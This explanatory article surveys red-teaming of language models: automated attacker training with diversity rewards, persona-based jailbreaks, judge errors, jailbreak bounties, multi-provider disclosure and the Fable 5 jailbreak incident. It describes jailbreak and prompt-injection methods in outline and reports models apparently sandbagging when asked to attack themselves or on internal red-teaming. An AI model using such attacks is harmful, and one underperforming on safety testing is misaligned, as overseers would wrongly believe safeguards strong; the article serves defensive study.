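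Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. Providers have made their models much harder to break, and the targets have changed. Contestants needed little more than skill with language to fool a chatbot, and the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. A contestant attacking an agent may have to work out which websites or files it will read, plant something there, and follow what happens through several tools. Conventional hacking skills counted as much as skill with AI in Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, a contest in late 2025 about breaking into computer networks through coding agents.

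The evidence for this decline is mostly Fredrikson's own account. The Arena's chat community still has about 15,000 members, although he says it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people interested. The drop from almost 2,000 contestants to 464 is consistent with what he says, but the second contest was shorter and offered less than a quarter of the prize money. Fredrikson also thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new Arena has permanent exercises for beginners and training certificates, and it invites the best performers to work on private tests. Some of these tests use models without their safeguards, and participants sign confidentiality agreements.

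### Search by program

Skilled people are scarce, so providers and researchers also have programs attack models. Most of these programs repeat the same four steps:

1. An attacker model writes a prompt intended to cause a particular failure.
2. The target model answers.
3. A judge, usually another model, scores the answer.
4. The attacker uses the score to write something better.

In the simplest version of step 4, the attacker reads its failed attempt and the judge's comments, then tries again. The more powerful version, called reinforcement learning, uses the score as a reward to train the attacker itself, making it more likely to write prompts that score highly.

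*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments at DeepMind that used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. Without further training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the trained attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible tended to produce an offensive reply.

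The researchers had expected something like this, so they added a penalty for moving too far from the attacker's original way of writing. The 78% figure came from the weakest penalty they tested. With a stronger penalty, the attacker's questions were about as varied and about as good at causing failures as questions written by paid human testers.

### Why the attacker repeats itself

The repetition follows from the arithmetic of the reward. Suppose an attacker knows several tricks, uses trick *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and succeeds with it at rate *s*ᵢ. If the reward counts only successes, the average reward is

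*p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + *p*₃*s*₃ + …

The attacker's probabilities of choosing each trick must add up to one, so it gets the highest average success rate by always using the trick that works most often. If one trick works 60% of the time and another 55%, an attacker that divides its attempts equally averages 57.5%, and every attempt it moves to the better trick raises the average. Training that rewards successful attacks therefore pushes the attacker towards using the first trick alone, even though its designers wanted a list of weaknesses and the second trick may reveal a completely different one.

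Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, changed the problem at OpenAI. A language model first produces thousands of different goals, each with its own test of success and a simple example attack. The attacker then makes a sequence of attempts at each goal and can see what it tried before. With the paper's notation simplified, the reward for each attempt is

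*R* = *S* × *E* × *D* × *L*

*S* is the judge's score for success. *E* measures how close the attack stays to the example, which keeps attacks on different goals from converging. *L* lowers the reward for long attacks. *D* is the diversity term:

*D* = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt in the sequence)

*E* applies only to the first attempt in a sequence and *D* only to the later ones. Because the terms multiply, a high score on one cannot make up for a score near zero on another. Suppose the attacker has just used the trick that works 60% of the time. Ignoring length, repeating it with a similarity of 0.95 gives an expected score of 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. Switching to the trick that works 55% of the time, with a similarity of 0.4, gives 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, which is eleven times as high.

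To compute similarity, a program converts each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. Two attacks that use the same tactic, such as disguising a request as satire, can still score as dissimilar if their subjects differ. In one version of the method, the researchers therefore removed the part of each list that reflected the attack's goal, so that *D* compared only style.

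They tested several attackers on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model. In the results below, a diversity of zero means the attacks were practically identical.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success, with a length penalty | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Also penalised for resembling earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
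| Rewarded for success and closeness to varied examples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus *D* | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with *D* comparing style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Without any reward for variety, the attacker succeeded nearly every time with essentially one attack. The full method succeeded 17 percentage points less often, but its attacks differed far more in style. Results varied a lot between training runs. These success rates also count anything that a general content filter flagged. When the researchers checked whether the attackers had achieved the specific goals they were given, the rate was 15% for the version without *D* and only 3% for the versions with it. The attackers had mostly learned to produce something the filter would flag and to ignore their assigned goals. In a separate test on prompt injection, which measured success only by the specific goal, the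 versions with *D* succeeded 35% to 42% of the time.

Attackers can also satisfy a diversity term with superficial changes. Beutel and colleagues added the length penalty because their attacker could make its attacks look different by padding them with arbitrary text. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes the same problem in newer tools. The developers of one, RL-Hammer, reported that it met their diversity requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

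A large collection of successful attacks can be much less useful than it looks. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities, whose study Zorz reports, compared RL-Hammer with another tool, PISmith. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies in new ways. Attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, and their own tool gives extra reward for new techniques rather than new wording.

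A check for duplicates can also miss repetition. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) followed an attacker through three training runs. In each run, the average distance between its attacks fell by more than a third, in one case from 0.221 to 0.143. At the end, a duplicate check would still have passed at least 79% of the attacks, because a paraphrase can keep the same template and fall below the similarity threshold.

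### When the judge is wrong

The results of an automated search also depend on how accurately the judge identifies failures. Suppose a target fails on one attack in a thousand, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred. Out of 100,000 attacks, the judge will report about 100 real failures and 1,000 false ones. Training the attacker can make this worse, because it gets the same reward for a false report as for a real failure. Beutel and colleagues call this an open problem and report only anecdotal evidence that narrower tests of success reduce it.

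Missed failures are harder to notice than false alarms. If the judge doesn't flag a failure, nobody sees it, and the attacker learns to avoid the prompts that caused it. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the judge's threshold to catch more real failures, though this also produces more false alarms for people to check.

When the target is an agent, the judge can examine what the agent did instead of what it wrote. In the injection contest, programs checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. Some newer benchmarks inspect the simulated system afterwards to see, for example, whether money has moved. These checks work well for actions, but they can't determine whether written output, such as a paragraph about chemistry, is dangerous.

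### Newer search methods

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (May 2026) extended RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites harmful requests according to a fixed list of harms and attack styles. They had it also rewrite each request as a particular person might phrase it. Some of these personas were expert red teamers, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor.

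Across six target models, attacks by RainbowPlus alone succeeded 15.3% of the time. Adding expert personas that a model generated to suit each request raised the success rate to 22.3% and the diversity score from 0.592 to 0.632. A single handwritten persona, a historical revisionist, succeeded more often (25.7%), but its attacks were slightly less varied than those of RainbowPlus alone. Generated personas of ordinary users produced the most varied attacks (0.670) but succeeded hardly more often than RainbowPlus alone (16.0%). Deng and colleagues suspect that a persona's motives help an attack succeed, while details such as age and job mainly add variety.

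These gains are modest and were measured on models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diversity score also counts repeated words, so by itself it can't show whether the personas led to new tactics or only new vocabulary. The researchers' comparison of distinctive terms in the successful prompts is some evidence of new tactics. The personas' successful prompts drew on a wider range of approaches than the original program's, which relied heavily on historical settings.

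*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, October 2026) divides step 4 of the loop into two jobs: working out why an attack failed and writing the next one. When separate sessions did both jobs, as is usual, the attacks eventually succeeded on 57.3% of tasks. When the researchers asked the target to explain the failure in the same session and passed its explanation to a separate attacker, the success rate rose to 63.2%. The gain was larger for indirect prompt injection (7.4 percentage points) than for direct requests (2.9), probably because an injection can fail at many stages that an outside critic doesn't see.

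Much of the benefit came from the target's written reasoning. When the researchers removed it, success fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.7, success with direct requests fell from 42% to 25%. This somewhat supports giving trusted testers access to a model's reasoning, which outsiders often can't see.

When the target also had to write the next attack on itself, success dropped to 46.2%. It refused to cooperate in 47.8% of tasks, up from 13.9%, which explains much but not all of the drop. One agent built on GPT-5.1 refused only 3.6% of the time, yet success with direct requests fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability without refusing, but they don't claim to have shown that it was intentional.

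Sandbagging would matter beyond this experiment, because providers increasingly test one model with another. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a dedicated attacker that the company trained. In November 2026, Kovacs reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI had found one of its models underperforming on red-teaming work. A provider that doesn't notice such underperformance may conclude that its safeguards are strong when the attack was weak.

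Automated search can also find universal jailbreaks, the attacks that providers worry about most. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced a technique that generates them automatically against the best-defended systems.

### What people and programs miss

People and programs tend to find different failures. Perez and colleagues compared questions from paid human testers with those generated by their attacker programs. They found that 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, against at most 19% for the trained programs and 2.3% for the untrained one. The human testers mostly tried to provoke the chatbot, as a hostile user would, while the programs' more innocent questions revealed more cases in which an ordinary user would get an offensive reply unprovoked.

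Human testers are also limited by what they know and what they are willing to write. Deng and colleagues watched 11 industry practitioners write personas and use them to attack models. Ten of the 11 wrote a persona based on themselves, and participants were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when writing as "I" than when writing about an invented character. One said the first person felt too close and that they "kept pulling back". A tester who holds back in this way may stop just before the model would have failed.

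A program has no such reluctance, unless its safety training makes it refuse, and it can run all night. But it looks only for failures that someone has described to it. The testers who heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice recognised at once that something was wrong, whereas an automated judge that checks transcripts for harmful text would have missed it. Programs are also poor at imitating people they know only from description. One practitioner in the persona study said that most of the generated prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group, and the researchers admit that the personas could be stereotypes. Such prompts could easily miss bad advice that a model gives only when someone writes the way members of a community really do.

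When people and programs work together, they offset some of these weaknesses. The practitioners said the program's suggestions, even ones they didn't intend to follow, got them out of repetitive patterns. Those who edited the generated prompts more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). With 11 participants, these figures are only suggestive, and the number of edits could partly reflect a participant's experience or enthusiasm. Still, they fit how an expert works by hand, changing one promising attack bit by bit instead of starting again.

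Automated searches depend on people for their starting points. Beutel and colleagues took the goals for their jailbreak experiment from attacks that human testers had written for Anthropic, and PersonaTeaming started from a standard list of harmful requests. The attacking program can produce many variations of what is on such a list, but it won't test requests about computer code unless someone adds them.

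## How outside researchers report what they find

Where an outside researcher should report a flaw depends mostly on the kind of flaw. Large providers usually have a public channel for ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that lets one customer read another's files, but most of these channels exclude jailbreaks. The few programmes that do accept jailbreaks are for techniques that produce dangerous information, so a researcher who got the murderer's name out of the chatbot by asking about the funeral would probably earn nothing from any of them.

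### Invited bounties for jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outsiders for universal jailbreaks that draw dangerous biological information from their models, and both choose who may take part. People apply to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* through HackerOne, which manages bug bounties for other companies. Anthropic gives those it accepts free access to its most advanced model with the current classifiers, and a set of harmful questions about biology. They have to find one technique that gets past the classifiers and produces detailed answers to many of the questions. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

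OpenAI has repeatedly changed the terms of its bug bounties. In July 2025, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got ChatGPT Agent to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, cut the number of questions to five but required the prompt to work in a new chat without triggering moderation. The first person to clear all five would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. A tester who expected someone else to finish first therefore had little reason to spend weeks on it.

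On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The new reward applied to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 through 27 July, and only to GPT-5.6 after that. OpenAI promised to tell researchers in the programme about later changes in scope, so people outside it may not know which newer models the bounty now covers.

Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's permission to describe the test questions, the classifiers, the models or any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may store, share or publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications.

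Anthropic treats computer-security jailbreaks differently. In 2026, the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, within days of its launch, after a report of a jailbreak. Anthropic later reviewed it with the government and Amazon. When the model returned in July, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get past its computer-security safeguards. Anyone may submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic pays nothing, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

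A report to this programme has to show Fable 5 doing something that its classifiers should block. Anthropic wants them to block malware and ransomware. Until it can better identify legitimate users, it also wants them to block penetration testing and the writing of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. They aren't meant to block debugging or patching known flaws, so getting Fable 5 to do either doesn't count as a jailbreak. Anthropic also excludes tricks that reveal the model's standing instructions, since it publishes those.

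| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| What counts | A universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to set questions | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set challenge | Jailbreaks of Fable 5's computer-security safeguards |
| Highest reward | $35,000 | $50,000 | None |
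| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent | The agreement covers all findings | Once the researcher and Anthropic agree on timing |
| Telling other affected providers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains the difference between Anthropic's two programmes. The timing supports them, since the open programme followed the government's intervention. But the programmes also cover different subjects, which could justify some extra caution about biology. If a jailbreak helps someone find a software flaw, the software's owner can still patch it, but nobody can patch the human body after a model has explained how to make a pathogen more dangerous. This is a good reason to keep the model's answers secret, though it doesn't explain why participants are barred from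 even mentioning a jailbreak that no longer works.

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form, separate from the bounty, for reporting universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to send such a jailbreak therefore seems too strong in Anthropic's case, though a form is of limited help if the sender can't tell whether the right team will read it.

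### Open bounties

OpenAI accepts reports about many other AI failures through a public programme it launched in March (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers prompt injections that make a user's agent leak private information or do something harmful, other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways of evading account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope; OpenAI's examples are getting a model to use rude language or to repeat something that a search engine would easily find. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear fix.

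OpenAI decides the reward amounts. According to SecurityWeek, it pays the top reward, $7,500, for a severe problem that the researcher can reproduce consistently and knows how to mitigate.

A prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify. With this rule, triage takes much less staff time. An attack that works 50% of the time has only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, so staff can confirm it in a few minutes, while an attack that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all five tries. But the rule excludes the 10% attack, which would hijack about a hundred agents if a thousand people's agents read a web page containing it.

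Reports of ordinary security flaws earn much more. OpenAI raised its rewards for them in November 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one $100,000. Multipliers for good reports and a five-tier loyalty scheme for regular contributors bring the maximum to $172,000. OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward and paid the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days.

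The best security report can therefore earn more than three times as much as a universal jailbreak for biology. OpenAI may have to pay more because people who can break into computer systems have plenty of other well-paid work, not because it considers the security report three times as important.

Anthropic has closed its separate disclosure programme for security flaws and now sends researchers to its open bounty on HackerOne. The terms are more favourable to researchers than those of its biology programme. Anthropic supports their right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing, but they may not tell anyone else about a flaw until they have written confirmation. They may report similar flaws to other companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also forbids researchers to compromise other people's accounts, deceive the company's staff or demand payment in exchange for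 a report.

These rules set no deadline for Anthropic to give written confirmation, so a researcher who reports a flaw could wait a long time for it. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, however, it aims to share details publicly with defenders after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out.

### Firms and testers that providers bring in

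Security firms under contract don't need to compete for a bounty. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from a firm called Cathedral would work alongside its staff, using OpenAI's own models to attack its defences. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an earlier effort of this kind, which mobilised more than 250 people to find and fix flaws across the company. An announcement about Hacktron, another security firm, followed four days after the Cathedral one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) describes Hacktron's task as checking whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services. Both jobs are closer to penetration testing than to jailbreaking. A bounty hunter testing the same connections would have to follow the third party's terms of service, at least where OpenAI's safety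 bounty covers those connections.

Reports from invited testers can also reach the right people quickly. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, more than three weeks before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model with its biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help evading screening, which earlier models had usually refused. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. OpenAI provided a variant that refused every request in the test. SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, fifteen days after the model's release.

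Versions with the full safeguards had always refused these requests, so an ordinary user would probably never have seen the problem. An outsider without SecureBio's access could not have found it and would have had no obvious way to get a changed model within a week.

### One flaw, many providers

A bounty connects a researcher with one company, which is awkward when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models. In ordinary computer security, researchers can report a flaw that affects several companies' products to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988, it has collected reports, told the affected companies, helped arrange fixes and published advisories, so no single company can suppress a report indefinitely.

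David Kuzsmar reported a jailbreak that used an invented scenario, and Jacob Liddle reported another that alternated between harmful and ordinary requests. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), also numbered VU#667211, lists eight affected services for the first and seven for the second, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Almost the same wording worked on all of them.

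CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI of the jailbreaks on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X, whose service includes Grok, on 8 April. It published its note on them on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days to respond and X had 17. By then, CERT/CC had printed a statement from DeepSeek and reported receiving none from the other six. But Christopher Cullen, who wrote the note, states that various providers sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. It isn't clear how to reconcile these accounts. Some providers may have made repairs without providing a statement for publication, but a reader can't tell which.

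DeepSeek's reply shows why the usual process fits jailbreaks badly. Its staff argued that the model had invented the supposedly secret internal details in the example, so nothing had leaked. They didn't dispute that someone could get past DeepSeek's safeguards, but they called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and disputed that CERT/CC should be recording it. The note accordingly lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although it also includes DeepSeek among the services on which that jailbreak works.

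An advisory about ordinary software can also name the version that removes a flaw. This is harder for AI models, because providers may change their models and classifiers without announcing a new version, and a jailbreak that has stopped working may work again with slightly different wording. CERT/CC rated the two jailbreaks as low severity on their own, though it thought an attack was more likely because they worked on so many services.

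### Flaws in the software around a model

The ordinary process worked much better for some flaws that the security firm Alt Security found in 2026 in software built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI assistants use other programs. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and gave it to a foundation run by the Linux Foundation a year later. Alt Security co-founder Noa Hen said in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) that the flaws came mainly from how developers had used the standard, not from the standard itself. Alt Security therefore had to deal with many separate maintainers, and reporting everything to Anthropic would not have got the software fixed.

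One flaw was in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) program that lets an assistant manage a customer's cloud account. In a controlled test, the researchers got past some of its authentication checks and performed operations they had no permission for. AWS confirmed the flaw in a bulletin on 27 October, told users to upgrade, and thanked Yuval Elbar, one of the researchers, for reporting it. Three more flaws in a tool for managing software projects could expose source code and passwords in some setups. Another flaw, in the open-source platform Ruflo, could expose private networks.

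By 25 November, when Matthews reported the findings, maintainers had fixed all five flaws that Alt Security had made public. The firm had also privately disclosed dozens of others, many of which were still unfixed. These numbers come from Alt Security, whose business benefits from concern about MCP, but AWS independently confirmed at least one of the flaws in its bulletin.

After starting by hand, the researchers used an AI tool to speed up the search, and Elbar said it took three days. Hen said that companies get so many warnings that "they can't fix it all". If so, finding flaws faster will become less useful unless repairs speed up too. In its policy for its own reports to others, Anthropic commits to sending them no faster than maintainers can absorb them, which seems a sensible rule for anyone who searches with AI.

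### Where jailbreaks have no official route

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and other problems with a model's content from any disclosure programmes they have. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers to receive reports through the product itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given only a few examples.

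They also tried Google's alternative. A user can give a reply a thumbs-down and label it as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. Google also has a form for reporting content that is illegal in the user's country, where it warns that it may take no action. Neither gives the user a place to explain a technique that works across hundreds of questions, which the provider would need to know to stop it.

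SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots that included partly blacked-out evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is a single case, and someone may have read the message, but a researcher who receives only an automated reply can't tell whether the danger remains.

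Researchers may instead report to a third party. 0DIN, for example, runs a bounty for jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks of training data. It says it already had eleven jailbreaks for Fable 5 when news broke of the one that interrupted the model's release. The claim also promotes 0DIN, and it is hard to judge how much the jailbreaks matter without knowing what each one produced.

Other researchers post what they find on social media. Anyone can do this without signing anything, and a popular post may attract attention that an email doesn't. But it can also give attackers a working method before the provider can respond. Careful researchers leave out the details to avoid this, but then nobody else can check the claim.

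Another disputed jailbreak claim about Fable 5 had this problem. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* says such arguments have little reproducible evidence on either side, so people tend to believe whichever party has more standing. It notes that jailbreaks have no formal process comparable to CVE, the public system that gives each known software flaw its own number. Neither side can cite an independent test to settle the matter, and the public learns mainly that the researcher and the company disagree.

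### The argument over secrecy

Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for providers and governments. Both stand to gain from better terms for outside researchers, but they also have direct experience of the current terms. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts inside the companies, finds that providers dispute the severity of the flaws it reports and decide alone when to fix them.

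They accept that researchers should not publish a working jailbreak before the provider has had time to stop it. The terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks. Providers could also have reasons to keep old jailbreaks secret. A description of one may help someone build a new one, and a method that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's.

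A participant in Anthropic's biology bounty might discover that their technique also works on models from OpenAI and Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether the bounty's agreement allows the participant to warn either company. If it doesn't, the agreement keeps the warning from people who could fix those models, even though its purpose is to keep dangerous information from attackers. Anthropic lets researchers warn others in both of its open programmes, so it evidently doesn't consider such warnings unworkable in general.

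Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that reputation matters more to providers than they admit. A provider that advertises how well its model has resisted outside testers looks worse when a participant announces a successful jailbreak. Lawsuits may also be a concern. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove that the company had been negligent, which gives the company a reason not to acknowledge unsolicited reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from AI, but later withdrew its support. This is evidence that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that it or any other provider ignores reports for that reason, since an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

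It is also hard to say how many capable testers the agreements drive away. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have to stay silent and could do nothing if OpenAI rejected their work. One wrote that the subject closely matched their interests but that signing was "a lot to ask". These comments are weak evidence of how many people stayed away. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has similar doubts about such agreements in ordinary security, where researchers traditionally agreed to wait a few months and then published.

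Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. Participants would keep full prompts and harmful replies secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the provider had fixed the flaw or an agreed period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected providers. This would preserve most of the protection that secrecy offers. A general description might still help an attacker choose where to look, but only after the provider had time to respond, and users would learn that the safeguards had failed.

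### Legal protection for researchers

Trying to obtain harmful replies breaks most providers' rules, so a provider could close the account of a researcher who tests its model without an invitation, or threaten legal action. Security programmes often include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish research done in good faith. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this promise may not clearly protect people who test for jailbreaks if the programme excludes jailbreaks.

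*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks providers for two separate commitments. The legal one is not to sue researchers for good-faith safety testing that follows the provider's disclosure rules. The technical one is not to suspend their accounts for such testing. The technical commitment matters because an account ban can end a project even without legal action, and because a provider's monitoring can't easily distinguish researchers from attackers. That difficulty also makes the commitment hard to offer, since an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Someone would have to check applicants beforehand or review bans afterwards.

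Invited testers largely avoid the problem. Anthropic gives its bounty participants a special version of the model for authorised testing, and OpenAI switched off bans for UK AISI. Everyone else has to work out what each programme covers. For example, HackerOne's record for Anthropic's closed disclosure programme lists the platform's standard safe harbour as active, but the field for a separate AI safe harbour is empty. It may be empty only because nobody filled it in, but a cautious researcher would want a clear answer before starting.

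One company's promise also can't bind another. For example, a researcher testing an agent that connects to an online shop may have the provider's permission but not the shop's.

### Proposals for a shared clearinghouse

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a system for passing reports to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar institution, which they call a clearinghouse. Researchers could send jailbreaks to this independent organisation at any time of year. Its staff would check the sender's identity, have specialists judge the dangerous replies, and notify all the affected providers and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited period for repairs, it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from the providers'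 contributions, and report how long each provider took to fix its models.

A clearinghouse would solve the problem of the jailbreak that works on three companies' models. It would also reduce each provider's control over how serious a report looks. But it would hold a large collection of working attacks on many models, so a theft would expose more than a breach at any one provider could. It would also depend on providers for money while publishing figures that might embarrass them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say little about how to handle either problem.

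Some of the parts already exist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which members have agreed to share information about flaws, though outsiders can't see how much they share. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also consider FLARE-AI a first step. A group from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released this open-source tool in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws straight to CERT/CC, which can then coordinate the response, so researchers don't have to find the right contact at every company. The tool can't make companies reply, however. In the case of VU#667211, six of the seven companies that CERT/CC notified gave it no statement.

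## Deciding how serious a report is

Provider staff who underrate a report leave a dangerous flaw open, and those who overrate one may block a lot of useful work to stop something harmless. In June 2026, a leading model went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks because of a disagreement over one report.

### From report to repair team

Staff begin by trying to reproduce the failure. If a researcher reports that the publisher's chatbot gave away the murderer when asked about the funeral, staff run the same prompt many times on the same version of the model, since a single refusal proves little. They also need to confirm which model answered. When a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek. The researcher may have made an honest mistake. SC Media's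 *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* describes how Fable 5's safeguards pass some computer-security requests to a less powerful model, and a user could easily credit Fable 5 with that model's answer.

Next, staff check whether the output is accurate and harmful. For example, a chatbot that names the wrong murderer has not leaked a mystery novel's ending. Anyone with the manuscript can check the name quickly, but only a specialist can judge instructions for a dangerous experiment. Code is often easier to check, because staff can run it on an isolated computer and see whether it works.

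They then compare the output with what people can already get elsewhere. If a newspaper has printed the ending of the novel, the chatbot's leak adds little. SecurityWeek reports that the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past its safeguards. An outsider couldn't have done this review, because only the provider has the records.

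A report usually contains a few examples, so staff also have to find out how widely the technique works. It may be a universal jailbreak even if the examples are modest, or depend on a single lucky phrase even if they are alarming. Staff test this by trying the technique on other books and other secrets, much as the tester did when looking for the flaw.

Finally, the provider has to decide who will fix the problem. If the chatbot gave a hint that no rule covered, the people who write the rules have to decide what the model should do. If a classifier missed a clear violation, the classifier team has to fix it. The deadline depends on the severity. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting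 up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Most reports will be far less severe, and the promise includes no deadline for those.

### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Both share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

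Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger than for any earlier model. A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore have received only a harmless answer to a request within that margin.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report. Officials also heard that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model, and on 12 June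 the Commerce Department imposed export controls.

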